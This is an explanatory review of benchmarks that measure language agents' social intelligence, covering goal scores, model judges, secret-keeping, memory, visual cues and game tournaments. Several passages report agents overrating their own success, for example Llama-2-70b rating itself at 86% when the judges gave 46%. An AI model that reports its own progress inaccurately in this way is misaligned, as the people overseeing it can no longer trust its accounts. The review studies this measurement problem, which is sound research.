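GPT-4o came first, 0.2 points ahead of Qwen2.5-14b, and the much larger Qwen2.5-72b came third. GPT-4o had also written the scenes and was one of the three judges. Mou and colleagues warn that a model may find tasks easier if it created them. With a lead this small, the order of the top three means very little.

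The transcripts make it obvious why the Llama-2 models did badly. In one scene, an agent had to respond calmly to a woman's flirting but flirted back. In another, an FBI agent at an art exhibit wanted advice on an investigation but spent the conversation on introductions and small talk, then introduced the case again as if for the first time. A third character wanted a fortune-teller to reveal his romantic future, but he flirted with her and never got a prediction.

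Mou and colleagues examined four models by goal type. They had the most success when characters had to cooperate or look after a relationship. Competing and settling conflicts went worst, and those were also the goals on which the models most overestimated their own progress. Larger models did much better than Llama-3-8b at exchanging information and identifying with a group, but conflict resolution was difficult for all four.

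The paper describes this as a weakness in high-level growth needs. But its scheme also classes cooperation as a growth need, and cooperation is one of the things the models did best. A simpler explanation is that agents do worse when another character wants something incompatible. GPT-4's soft bargaining in SOTOPIA also fits this explanation.

More characters generally made goals harder to achieve. But scenes with five characters were easier than scenes with four, because most of them had relatively easy goals, such as chatting casually with friends. The kind of goal seems to matter more than the size of the group. Changing the conversation length to 10 or 20 turns had no consistent effect.

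Mou and colleagues also paired different models with each other. They had GPT-4o label each character as a sender, whose main goal is to share information or opinions, or a receiver, whose main goal is to understand and react. These are the goal scores averaged over all partners:

| Model | As sender | As receiver |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-14b | 88 | 87 |
| Llama-3-8b | 82 | 84 |
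| GPT-3.5-turbo | 81 | 83 |

AgentSense concludes that senders have the harder role because they have to take the initiative. The two weaker models each scored two points lower as senders than as receivers, but the two stronger models scored slightly higher as senders. A weak sender also lowered the whole scene's score more than a weak receiver did. The scene scored 86% with Llama-3-8b as the sender and GPT-4o as the receiver, and 88% with the roles swapped. These gaps are all small, and they depend on GPT-4o having labeled the roles correctly.

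### Who decides whether a goal was achieved

The outside judges' scores differ by less than 10 points for most models, but by 55 for Llama-2-13b, which got 17% from GPT-4o, 30% from Qwen2.5-72b and 72% from Llama-3-70b. GPT-4o scored Llama-2-13b 60 points below Qwen2.5-7b, while Llama-3-70b scored it as high as Qwen2.5-7b.

Llama-3-70b is probably the judge that's wrong. Llama-2-13b's transcripts showed frequent trouble staying in role, moving the conversation forward and answering the other characters, and even the other agents in its scenes, which ran on the same model, rated it as achieving only 10% of its goals. Llama-3-70b generally seems poor at telling good play from bad. It scored every model except Llama-2-7b between 72% and 82%, which is too high for the worst agents and lower than the other judges' scores for the best ones.

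Llama-3-70b also came last of the three in a comparison with human judgments. Mou and colleagues checked 584 goals from 100 conversations by hand. GPT-4o agreed with the human judgment on 82% of them, Qwen2.5-72b on 79% and Llama-3-70b on 74%. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many goals people marked as achieved. If people marked 80% as achieved, a judge that marked every goal as achieved would also have been right 80% of the time.

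The majority vote limits the effect of one bad judge. Llama-3-70b can't pass a goal that the other two judges reject, but its vote decides every goal on which they disagree. That explains how Llama-2-13b's majority score, 30.9%, came out slightly higher than the scores GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72b each gave it.

Mou and colleagues also report that judges favor models from their own family. The effect is small among the top models. Qwen2.5-72b put Qwen2.5-14b ahead of GPT-4o by 0.8 points, GPT-4o put itself ahead by less than 0.1, and Llama-3-70b rated GPT-4o above itself. This bias is enough to change which model comes first, but it can't explain a gap as large as Llama-2-13b's.

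Agents are even less reliable when they rate themselves. Mistral-7b rated itself highest, at 95% of its goals achieved, but the judges put it at 82%. Llama-2-70b gave itself 86%, while the judges gave it 46%. Across the eleven models, the rank correlation with the majority vote is 0.55 for self-ratings and 0.82 for ratings by the other agents. But those other agents were copies of the model they were rating, and Mistral-7b's copies gave the most generous ratings.

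Self-ratings can still be useful for measuring overconfidence. The models were most overconfident about the goals they were worst at. This matters because an agent that wrongly judges a quarrel to be settled will stop trying to settle it.

### What the conversation adds to the private facts

One weakness of basing a benchmark on famous scripts is that the models were probably trained on them. Mou and colleagues tested for this by showing each model the background of each of the 245 templates and asking which script it came from. No model got more than 7% right, and GPT-4o got 4%. The agents' dialogue also shared little wording with the original scenes. So the models weren't simply reciting scripts such as *Friends*, though a model might still vaguely remember how a scene goes without being able to name its source.

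A second, blind test had a more worrying result. Models answered 100 of the questions about private facts before any conversation, three times each. GPT-4o got 62% right, compared with 77% after the conversations.

| Model | Before the conversation, % | After the conversation, % | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62 | 76.9 | +15 |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 60 | 76.1 | +16 |
| Qwen2.5-14b | 61 | 75.0 | +14 |
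| Qwen2.5-7b | 55 | 74.8 | +20 |
| Llama-3-70b | 59 | 73.1 | +14 |
| Llama-3-8b | 54 | 69.7 | +16 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 51 | 68.4 | +17 |
| Mistral-7b | 56 | 66.6 | +11 |
| Llama-2-70b | 40 | 36.8 | −3 |
| Llama-2-7b | 35 | 33.1 | −2 |
| Llama-2-13b | 35 | 28.6 | −6 |

The "after" column covers the full set of questions, so the differences are approximate. Still, GPT-4o could have earned most of its 77% without talking to anyone. If it kept all of its earlier correct answers, the conversation supplied the answer to about 39% of the questions it had got wrong. The Llama-2 models did not improve after the conversation, and seem to have done slightly worse.

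The order of the models also barely changes between the two columns, with a rank correlation of 0.92, or 0.79 without the Llama-2 models. A high score on private facts therefore mostly reflects how well a model guesses from the background and from what its own character knows, as in the gym photo example. The difference between the columns better measures what an agent learns from other people. By that measure, Qwen2.5-7b was the best model and GPT-4o was in the middle of the group.

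Even the difference is flawed, because in these runs the same model played both the character looking for the fact and the character hiding it, and the instructions told every agent to hide its secrets. If a model became much better at keeping secrets, its own score for finding them would go down.

Mou and colleagues tried to measure the two skills separately by pairing different models and scoring each as an attacker, which tries to infer the hidden fact, and as a defender, which tries to conceal it. The defender's score is 1 minus the attacker's success rate. GPT-4o was good in both roles. Qwen2.5-14b was good at finding facts but worse at hiding them, and Llama-3-8b was the reverse. Most models did poorly as defenders, and the paper concludes that they often reveal secrets.

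The blind test makes that conclusion less certain. If GPT-4o can guess 62% of the facts in advance, a character that revealed nothing would get a defender's score of only about 38% against it. When GPT-4o played both sides, 23% of the facts stayed hidden. So agents do leak facts, but the score also counts as leaked many facts that they never revealed. The defender's score would be fairer if it counted only the questions that the attacker couldn't answer beforehand.

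Five people also played one character each in a sample of 20 tasks, with either GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 playing the others.

| Who played the character | Goals, % | Private facts, % |
|---|---|---|
| A person, with GPT-4o as partner | 87.5 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o, with GPT-4o as partner | 80.8 | 77.1 |
| A person, with GPT-3.5 as partner | 83.3 | 77.9 |
| GPT-3.5, with GPT-3.5 as partner | 72.9 | 68.8 |

People achieved more of their goals than the models did in the same roles, but they were worse than GPT-4o at working out GPT-4o's secrets. They found GPT-3.5's secrets more easily because it tended to reveal them. People also revealed secrets. GPT-3.5 answered 74% of the questions about private facts when it had a human partner and 62% when it didn't, and Mou and colleagues observed that people sometimes gave away information to reach their goals. That may be sensible in real life, but AgentSense scores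 goals and secrets separately and cannot credit someone who reveals a harmless secret to end an argument.

The paper also states that playing with humans helps the agents complete their own goals. GPT-4o's goal completion rose from 75% to 79%, but GPT-3.5's fell from 76% to 75%. With 20 tasks, neither change is strong evidence of an effect.

### Later runs

Researchers have since run AgentSense on newer models, mostly to test whether a training method developed on other scenes carries over. *SocialVeil* (2026) reports a goal score of 77.2% for Qwen2.5-7B before training, close to the 77.4% in the original study, so the measure can be reproduced. Qwen3-4B, a newer and smaller model, scored 83.0%. After training on conversations with communication barriers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.3% and Qwen3-4B scored 84.9%.

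Other papers may use different scoring rules. In SocialRL, Wang and colleagues report an average of 91.7% for GPT-5.5 but only 58.4% for untrained Qwen2.5-7B, because their judge gives one yes or no for a character's whole list of goals, as Gong and colleagues explain in their work on communication-efficient agents. This stricter rule could account for most of the drop, since an agent that achieves each of two independent goals 77% of the time achieves both only 59% of the time.

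The newest scores that include private facts are from November 2026. In *Agentic Social Strategy Discovery*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5-Flash on the 730 two-character scenarios (60% of the benchmark), with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. Qwen3.5-Flash achieved 87.1% of its goals, about the same as GPT-4o in the original study, and rated itself only slightly higher, at 89.0%. On private facts it scored 86.1%, nine points above GPT-4o.

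They then gave the model written advice on strategy, drawn from earlier practice conversations, and compared two ways of producing it: their own method, SoPivot, and an alternative. Even in 2026, which method scored higher depended on the rater, though the margins were tiny. The outside judge found that 89.0% of goals were achieved with SoPivot and 87.6% with the alternative, while the agents in the scenes scored the alternative slightly higher, both when rating themselves and when rating each other.

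The higher scores on private facts look like progress since 2024, when GPT-4o led with 77%. But newer models may also guess more of the answers from the background alone, and the two-character scenarios may be easier than the full set. Only a new blind test on the same questions would show how much more these models learn from the conversation.

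## What agents can see and remember during the interaction

In SOTOPIA and AgentSense, each agent knows only its own goals and secrets, starts every scene with no memory of earlier ones, and learns about the others through text alone. Researchers have changed each of these conditions, which affects both the scores and the kinds of failure a benchmark can detect.

### One writer or two agents

Many simulated conversations have a single author. One model receives both characters' goals and secrets and writes the whole dialogue, like a playwright. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, tested whether this makes models look more socially capable than they are. They ran SOTOPIA's 450 tasks in three modes:

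- SCRIPT: one model sees everything and writes both parts in one go.
- AGENTS: two separate agents take turns, each knowing only its own part, as in SOTOPIA.
- MINDREADERS: two separate agents take turns, but each also sees the other's goal and secret.

GPT-4 judged the results. These are the average goal scores, out of 10:

| Model | AGENTS | MINDREADERS | SCRIPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.95 | 7.45 | 8.44 |
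| Mixtral-8x7B | 7.49 | 8.30 | 8.40 |

GPT-3.5 scored 1.5 points higher when it wrote both parts than when separate agents played them, a larger gap than the 1.2 points between it and GPT-4 in the original SOTOPIA study. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap between the two setups to information asymmetry, meaning each agent lacks facts the other has. The scores from MINDREADERS, where agents can see each other's goals and secrets, only partly support this. Seeing that information accounts for 0.81 of Mixtral's 0.91-point gap, but only 0.50 of GPT-3.5's 1.49. The rest presumably comes from having one model write both parts, since neither character then has to win over an independent partner.

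The effect also depends on the scene. When the two strangers at a party looked for a mutual friend, MINDREADERS did about as well as SCRIPT, and both did much better than AGENTS. The SCRIPT dialogues first mentioned the mutual friend 13% of the way through on average, compared with 39% for AGENTS. In one SCRIPT dialogue, a man with a list of five friends asks almost immediately about Jacob, the mutual friend.

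In bargaining scenes, MINDREADERS scored well below SCRIPT even though its agents knew the other side's target price. SCRIPT dialogues ended in a sale 94% of the time and AGENTS dialogues only 30%, because separate agents tended to leave when a deal looked unlikely. Leaving isn't always a mistake, since in some of these scenes no price satisfies both sides.

Nine graduate students also compared pairs of dialogues and found SCRIPT much more natural. Separate agents were wordy and repetitive even when they could see each other's private information, so missing information can't be the main reason they sounded unnatural. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) warns against treating a plausible transcript as evidence of realism. The SCRIPT dialogues are a good example, because raters preferred them even though the characters acted on facts they could not have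 known.

Zhou and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 SCRIPT dialogues from new scenarios and tested it as a separate agent. Its goal score rose from 6.95 to 7.93, and its turns became much shorter. Raters still favored SCRIPT, but the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07).

But the model also learned some bad habits from the training. The share of bargaining scenes that ended in a sale jumped from 30% to 93%, probably because the model had learned to agree rather than to negotiate better. It barely improved at finding the mutual friend. It had learned to guess a name early, which only works for a writer who already knows the answer.

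Papers don't always disclose which mode they used. Zhou and colleagues had to read the code of Generative Agents, a well-known simulation from 2023, to find out how it produced its conversations. An early version used something close to SCRIPT.

### Failing to ask

Static tests share SCRIPT's weakness because they usually give one model all the facts it needs. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) measured how much this matters in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, using 65 group decisions. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate people. The facts they all share favor the wrong place. Each agent also has one fact that the others lack, for example that a dam upstream is about to release water, and the group can find the safe option only by combining these facts. The agents don't know that their information differs.

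Across 15 models, a single agent with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time, while groups with the facts divided among their members did so 30.1% of the time after discussion. On 18 of the tasks, making every agent disclose everything it knew in its first message raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 4% to 93%, so the agents could use the facts but hadn't been sharing them.

People have this problem too, though less severely. On three of the tasks, human groups chose correctly 39% of the time after discussion, compared with 60% for people who had all the facts. The figures for GPT-4.1 were 23% and 73%.

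Agents also fail to ask for information even when they know who has it. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts three to five agents in 160 workplace scenes, where they can send public and private messages and have a guide to each colleague's expertise. In 80% of the cases where an agent failed to request something it needed, it had never asked anyone. GPT-5 did best, scoring 0.62 out of 1 on a combined measure of sharing, asking, speed and keeping secrets.

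Keeping a running record of what the other participants knew and wanted raised GPT-4o's combined score from 0.15 to 0.40. Its rate of serious privacy violations fell from 9.2% to 2.7%, so it didn't have to leak more secrets to share more useful information.

### Forty meetings between the same characters

*LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) puts the same two characters through 40 consecutive episodes to test whether agents learn from earlier meetings, which a single episode can't show. Most of the scenes are unrelated, but some affect each other. For example, a character who has already donated to one charity may be reluctant to donate to the next.

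Agents were tested with two kinds of memory. In the simple version, they received the full text of every earlier episode. In the advanced version, they received a 200 to 300 word summary of each episode, covering what had happened, useful negotiation tactics and anything new about the other character.

With full transcripts of earlier episodes, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 all declined in goal completion and believability over the chain of episodes, and GPT-4o declined most. Agents adopted the other character's identity (a form of role drift), pursued goals from earlier episodes or opened with remarks about past events. A benchmark of single episodes would have measured only the start of this decline.

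With summaries, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 kept near-perfect scores throughout, and Llama 3.1 declined much less than before. The amount of text in memory therefore seems to have caused most of the decline. In another test with GPT-4o, 1,000-word summaries worked worse than 50-word ones.

The size of the fall in believability is less certain. GPT-4, which acted as the judge, had overlooked many faults late in the chain, so Goel and Zhu gave it a checklist of eight faults, including repetition, ignoring the other character and continuing to chat after reaching the goal. Each fault takes 5 points off a 10-point score, so any two reduce it to zero. A human annotator checked 400 of the faults GPT-4 had reported and rejected 18% of them.

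Agents could handle most scenes without referring to the past, so near-perfect scores didn't prove that they were using their memories. Goel and Zhu wrote five harder scenes that followed on from earlier ones. In one, an agent needs a trivia answer from a friend on the opposing team, who had needed an answer from the agent in an earlier episode. The four models tested with summaries scored between 6.6 and 6.9 for goals. GPT-4o scored 5.9 without memory, so summaries raised its score by only about one point.

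Human players, each paired with a model, kept their goal scores high even in the harder scenes. One player learned in episode 15 that the other character, a graphic designer, had many drawings to make for her projects. In episode 44, the player needed to borrow $3,000 and offered to help with the drawings in return. The character agreed to lend $2,000, though she would usually have offered about $500.

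Memory may not fully explain the models' drop, since the harder scenes also contain sharply opposed goals. In the trivia scene, for instance, the friend's goal is to avoid giving the answer away. But people coped with the same conflicts, partly by using what they remembered.

All the models in this study date from 2024, and newer memory benchmarks mostly test other things. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) tests models on questions about past conversations, and *Momento* (2026) tests whether an assistant can complete tasks such as reservations and orders over several sessions. Neither shows whether a current model would think of offering to help with the drawings.

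### Reading faces and posture

*Can Agents Read the Room?* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds AgentViSS from 240 scenes in the first season of the sitcom *Friends*. Each scene has a group picture and a portrait of every character, and an image model redraws the portrait when that character's expression changes. In one scene, Chandler claims to be fine, but his face and posture show that he isn't, and Monica comforts him. A text-only test that left out his expression would give Monica's agent no reason to doubt him.

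Every role comes with four tasks. In two of them, the agent plays the role by handling information in an assigned way, such as withholding or exaggerating it, and handling conflict in an assigned way, such as competing or avoiding. In the other two, it manages the interaction by adjusting to the other characters' words and expressions, and by achieving a particular result that involves someone else. Three model judges vote on each task, and a partial success counts for a quarter as much as a full one.

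The agents either turned the pictures into written descriptions first or worked directly from the images. The scores are out of 100:

| Model | Playing the role | Adjusting, descriptions | Adjusting, images | Result, descriptions | Result, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.8 | 71.8 | 34.1 | 90.6 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 96.6 | 61.7 | 30.6 | 78.0 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.8 | 56.3 | 34.0 | 77.4 | 76.2 |
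| Qwen3.5-9B | 92.6 | 47.4 | 40.9 | 72.9 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4 | 31.4 | 25.6 | 79.7 | 82.9 |
| GLM-4.6V | 97.6 | 47.4 | 25.8 | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 92.9 | 31.3 | 27.5 | 57.1 | 59.5 |
| Average | 94.4 | 49.6 | 31.2 | 75.2 | 73.6 |

The main scores are 94 for playing the role and 57 for managing the interaction. The 57 combines an average of about 74 for achieving results with 40 for adjusting to others, so most of the weakness is in adjusting. A short test of whether the agents stayed in character would have shown very few problems with most of these models.

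Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored almost 38 points lower on adjusting when it worked directly from the images. It could evidently see the expressions, since human raters gave its descriptions 2.94 out of 3. Wan and colleagues conclude that models can recognize visual cues but struggle to use them to make decisions.

The scoring rule may exaggerate this problem. It counts an adjustment as successful only if the agent notices a cue, analyzes it explicitly and then changes its behavior. An agent given a written description is probably more likely to mention the cue in its private thoughts, which the judges read. With images, agents' results fell by less than two points on average, and they should have fallen further if the agents really adjusted so much worse. The judges were also least consistent on this task, with all three agreeing only 56% of the time.

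The scores for results give better evidence that visible cues are difficult for models. In 85 of the 585 roles, success depended on something visible, such as another character's posture or gaze. Models averaged 56.5 on these roles and 77.4 on the rest, and scores dropped whether agents received images or descriptions. Agents without pictures did even worse, but they had been told not to claim to see facial expressions, which put them at a disadvantage on tasks about those expressions.

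Xu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Interaction*, measure what an agent achieves instead of relying on written analysis. In their benchmark, ALIVE-Bench, twelve vision models each work as a seller in a simulated clothing store, seeing the scene in first person. Gemini 3 Pro was the best at recognizing customers' actions and positions, but it sold to only 44% of customers. Claude Opus 4.6 was less accurate on both but sold to 63%.

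Across the twelve models, the rank correlation between recognizing actions and making sales is only about 0.25. It is about 0.9 for the customers' willingness to engage with the seller. The customers are also models, so this may partly reflect how Xu and colleagues designed them. With 32 episodes per model, small differences in sales mean little.

In a second setting, a group discussion, the models had to identify whom each person was looking at. The best model got 53% right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got only 33%, and in one case it mistook a glance between two other people for one directed at itself. In the store setting, several models sold less when three customers arrived at different times. A typical mistake was to wait outside the fitting room for one customer while the others gave up and left.

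## Scoring by outcome: games, negotiations and tasks with a definite result

ALIVE-Bench scores sellers by counting their sales, and other benchmarks use fixed rules to score outcomes in tasks involving parties, prices, meeting times and board games. No one has to rate the conversation, so a judge's mistakes can't affect the score. But the benchmark's designers still choose what counts as success, and that choice can change which model ranks first.

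### Saying yes and turning up

An agent can promise something in conversation and never do it. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Objectively Benchmarking Social Intelligence for Language Agents at Action Level*, built the STSS (Social Tasks in Sandbox Simulation) benchmark to catch this. It runs in the simulated town of Generative Agents, where characters plan their days and walk from place to place. One agent receives a task, such as holding a Valentine's Day party at a café at 7 p.m. GPT-3.5 plays the 10 to 12 other characters, who know nothing about the task at the start.

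A program then checks where each character was and when. If the host wants five guests and three arrive on time, the score is 0.6. An appointment earns full marks if both characters keep it and half marks if they get the location wrong. For a request for help, the score is the share of steps the helper completes, such as borrowing books from the library and delivering them to a dormitory.

The best agent was GPT-4 with an added planning step, which averaged 0.55 over 30 tasks. When Wang and colleagues tested only its conversations, it settled every necessary detail 81% of the time, and the listener's summary included all the details in 72% of cases. These percentages and the 0.55 measure different things, but the simulation reveals failures that can't be seen in the conversations alone. In one task, several friends agreed to exercise with Wolfgang in the park at 6 a.m., but most of them slept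 until 7.

Wolfgang's agent had done its part, and the friends who overslept were played by GPT-3.5. So his low score partly reflects the other characters' behavior, although someone who knew his friends' habits might have suggested a later time.

The scores are also noisy. Each agent had only one run because a full simulation cost about $300 per agent at 2023 prices, compared with $7.50 for 325 separate conversations. Without the planning step, GPT-4 scored 0 on appointments and GPT-3.5 scored 0.2, but there were only five appointment tasks.

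### Choosing a path through a script

A script with fixed branches costs far less to run than a simulated town. For *SOCIALEVAL*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) hired screenwriters to write 153 branching stories in Chinese, which GPT-4o translated into English. The model plays the main character, such as a student trying to escape bullying, and picks one of two or three ready-made lines at each branch. The stories average 9.5 possible routes and 1.4 successful endings.

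The benchmark tests the abilities behind these choices separately. It has 2,493 multiple-choice questions on 32 abilities, such as persuasion, and each asks which line shows the ability in question. Chen and colleagues tested 19 models, and 20 graduate students provided the human scores:

| Player | Goals, Chinese, % | Goals, English, % | Abilities, Chinese, % | Abilities, English, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
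| Average person | 61.8 | 55.2 | 80.2 | 79.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47.1 | 45.7 | 77.6 | 75.4 |
| o1 | 47.0 | 45.4 | 77.3 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o | 44.6 | 42.7 | 74.8 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.8 | 28.2 | 60.8 | 56.8 |

In Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 was 3 points behind the average person at recognizing abilities but 15 points behind at reaching goals. This resembles the gap between predicting an opponent and beating one in the rock-paper-scissors experiment.

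Models seem to do worse than people partly because they are too nice. Annotators labeled every line as positive, neutral or negative. In stories where people succeeded and models failed, the models chose positive lines more often, even when those lines led to failure. Models also did worst in stories where characters' interests clash. In competitive stories in Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 reached 32% of its goals and people reached 55%. Only 20 stories involve harming others, so the evidence for those is weaker.

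SocialEval needs no model judge, but its scores still depend on the opinion of a screenwriter, who decided in advance which lines would work. A blunt reply, for example, succeeds only if the screenwriter thought it would. The fixed options also leave out much of what a model might say. When five models wrote their own next line, annotators found a similar line among the options 67% of the time in Chinese and 60% in English.

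### Twenty-two games in one tournament

The rules of a game determine its result, so no writer has to imagine it. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten models on 22 games from five families. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between each family's ratings and the overall ratings.

| Family | Games | What players do | Examples | Correlation with overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
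| Normal-form | 6 | choose at the same time, mostly without talking | Prisoner's Dilemma, Minority Game | 0.55 |
| Economic | 4 | divide or trade resources | Bargaining, Public Goods | 0.04 |
| Bluffing | 4 | misrepresent hidden cards, dice or goods | Liar's Dice, Sheriff of Nottingham | 0.47 |
| Hidden-role | 6 | find secret opponents or avoid detection | Werewolves, Chameleon | 0.96 |
| Social strategy | 2 | form alliances and vote players out | Survivor, Dead Last | 0.85 |

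SocialGym uses a round-robin tournament to even out the effect of the partner. Every model plays every role, always against other models. In team games, one model fills all the seats on a side. Each model played 54 episodes of most games, and the tournament had 4,588 episodes in total.

The results become Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Ratings translate into an expected chance of winning:

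P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. SocialGym sets the average at 1,000 and counts a tie as half a win. GPT-5-mini came first with 1,122 and Qwen3-1.7B last with 922. With a gap of 200 points, GPT-5-mini should win about 76% of the time, so even the weakest model wins roughly one comparison in four.

Within this group, the ratings barely depend on which opponents a model faces. When He and colleagues recalculated them against only strong, middling or weak opponents, the ratings changed by 8 points on average. But the ratings may not carry over to stronger competition. Playing as the werewolves, GPT-5-mini won 89% of its games against the other models but only 37% against itself. None of the ten models was among the strongest available in 2026, and no people took part.

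Hidden-role games also get a separate rating for each side, which shows differences that a single rating would hide. In Resistance, players send teams on missions while hidden Spies try to sabotage them. GPT-5-mini was the best model on the Resistance side, with a rating of 1,296, but it was mediocre as a Spy, with 1,076. Qwen2.5-3B was almost as good a Spy, with 1,050, but did very poorly on the Resistance side, with 603.

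Some games favor one side regardless of who plays. In Chameleon, the lone Chameleon would lead by about 200 points even if everyone moved at random, so only the lead beyond that can be attributed to the models.

### How the weakest model came first

No model was best at everything. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the ten and last overall, came first in the games Sheriff of Nottingham, Insider and the Minority Game. Its play suggests it won them for reasons other than social skill.

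In Sheriff, merchants carry bags past a sheriff, who can inspect them or let them through. Merchants may smuggle contraband and offer bribes. Bags that came with a bribe held contraband 85% of the time, compared with 29% for the others. GPT-5-mini inspected only 20% of the bribed bags and usually took the bribe. Taking a bribe earned the sheriff slightly more than inspecting did, but a smuggler who got through gained about 5 gold relative to the sheriff, and the richest player wins. Qwen3-1.7B inspected 84% of bribed bags and did better, but it also inspected 79% of the other bags, so it hadn't learned to recognize smugglers.

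In Insider, a group asks yes-or-no questions to find a secret word. One player, the Insider, secretly knows the word and must help without being noticed. Qwen3-1.7B asked such poor questions that the Insider usually had to say the word, which revealed who the Insider was. The group caught the Insider in 76% of the games where someone found the word. GPT-5-mini's group found the word by asking good questions and caught the Insider only 26% of the time.

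The Minority Game rewards players for picking the less popular option. Random choice is an equilibrium, so no strategy can do much better against players who choose at random, and finishing first is weak evidence of social ability. Across all the normal-form games, the median model was only 10 points above a random player, compared with 205 in the hidden-role games.

Advice that worked in one game did not reliably help in others. GPT-5-mini read ten of its own games of Werewolves and wrote a strategy guide, which raised its win rate as the werewolves from 37% to 67%. Similar guides for Spyfall and Resistance made little difference, and using a guide from one game in another gave no clear benefit.

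### Talking and keeping secrets

Many of these games are poor tests of social intelligence if discussion doesn't affect the outcome. He et al. replayed four of them without the discussion phase. In Werewolves, GPT-5-mini's win rate as the villagers fell from 96% to 30%, and the gap between the best and worst ratings shrank from 725 points to 232.

Removing the discussion also removed a chance for the models to reason before voting. To separate the two effects, another version replaced the discussion with a private turn for each player to think. GPT-5-mini's villagers did no better, winning 22% of games. So their success came from what the players told each other, such as which suspects the Seer had inspected.

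Even the strongest models revealed too much in Chameleon. In this game, everyone except the Chameleon knows a secret word, and each player gives a clue to show that they know it. If the others catch the Chameleon, it can still guess the word. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never gave the word itself as a clue, but they named it in the later discussion in 70% and 96% of their games, respectively. In one game, the clues were "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout", and a player then explained that they all pointed to rugby. A caught Chameleon guessed correctly 63% of the time when a player had named the word and 15% otherwise. The instructions may be partly responsible, because they did not warn players that the Chameleon could read their messages.

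### What the ratings agree with

He and colleagues compared the ratings with six written tests. MMLU-Pro and GPQA measure general knowledge and reasoning, ToMBench and FANToM measure theory of mind, and ConfAIde and PrivacyLens test whether a model recognizes when it shouldn't share private information. These are the rank correlations across the ten models:

| SocialGym rating | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | ToMBench | FANToM | ConfAIde | PrivacyLens |
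|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Hidden-role | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Normal-form | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The overall rating agrees well with tests of theory of mind (0.89), but almost as well with tests of general knowledge (0.79). With only ten models, that difference could easily be chance. The rating may therefore mostly reflect general ability, which would be a failure of discriminant validity. Ratings from the economic games are almost unrelated to the general tests, but they are less reliable and rest on just two games.

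Secret-keeping is more distinctive. A program can measure it by checking whether a player states the secret word in a Chameleon clue or names the secret location in Spyfall. The two measures correlate at 0.85 and 0.91 with FANToM and at 0.76 and 0.65 with PrivacyLens, but at only 0.34 to 0.51 with the general tests. Winning has little relation to the privacy tests, so a benchmark that recorded only who won would not measure this ability.

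### Checking a judge against the scoreboard

Because the winner is known, SocialGym can also test how well a model judge's scores match the outcomes. Qwen3.8-27B read every transcript and gave the seven SOTOPIA-EVAL scores. Across 15,501 pairs of players with different results in the same episode, it gave the higher average score to the player who had done better 92.5% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. The judge's ranking of the ten models had a correlation of 0.98 with the Elo ranking.

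This result supports model judges less than it appears to, because the transcripts included the outcome. If a transcript states that the werewolves won, scoring whether they reached their goal requires little judgment. Agreement fell to 81.0% without the goal score, but the transcripts used to score qualities such as believability still showed who won. A stricter test would remove the outcome from the transcripts.

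HICO-Bench, by Kang and colleagues, uses everyday situations with no declared winner. In one scenario, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a client pitch. If she can attend, she should present and Leo should review her slide. If she can't, Leo should present. Only Maya knows whether she can attend, and the benchmark includes both versions, so an agent that always offers to take over will fail one of them. After talking, both agents separately write down what they agreed. A program checks that the two records match and that the plan suits both sides, and a model judge checks that the conversation supports it.

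High ratings often went to bad plans. The judge gave GPT-5.6 Luna 9.61 for goals and Gemini 3.7 Flash 9.54, but only 52% of Luna's conversations passed both checks, compared with 82.5% of Gemini's. With the program's check alone, 74% of Luna's and 87% of Gemini's passed, so part of the gap comes from the second judge.

The judges' goal scores put the thirteen models in roughly the same order as the share of conversations that passed, with a rank correlation of 0.78. A judge that ranks models well can still be a poor guide to whether a particular agreement will work.

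### Getting a good deal for someone else

A workable plan can still be a bad deal for the user. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, from May 2026, tests agents that act for a user when scheduling a meeting with someone whose preferences are the exact reverse of the user's and when buying a product from a seller.

Both tasks have a zone of possible agreement, the range of results that both sides could accept. In a purchase, it runs from the lowest price the seller would take to the highest the buyer would pay. Outcome optimality is the share of this range that the agent wins for its user. For a buyer, it is

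(buyer's limit − price paid) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit).

In the bicycle sale, Theo will pay at most 170 euros and Mara will take no less than 150. At a price of 160, Theo's agent scores (170 − 160) / (170 − 150), or 0.5. It would score 0.9 at 152 euros and 0.1 at 168. The sale goes through at all three prices, so a pass/fail test of whether Theo got the bicycle within his budget would give them the same mark.

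An agent can also get a good price by luck. Suppose Mara offers 155 and Theo's agent accepts without checking anything or making a counteroffer. It scores 0.75 for the outcome despite negotiating carelessly. Microsoft Research therefore adds a second measure, due diligence, which is the share of the agent's decisions that match what a fixed "reasonable agent" program would have done in the same position. That program gathers information first, opens with an offer that favors the user and concedes only after better options have failed.

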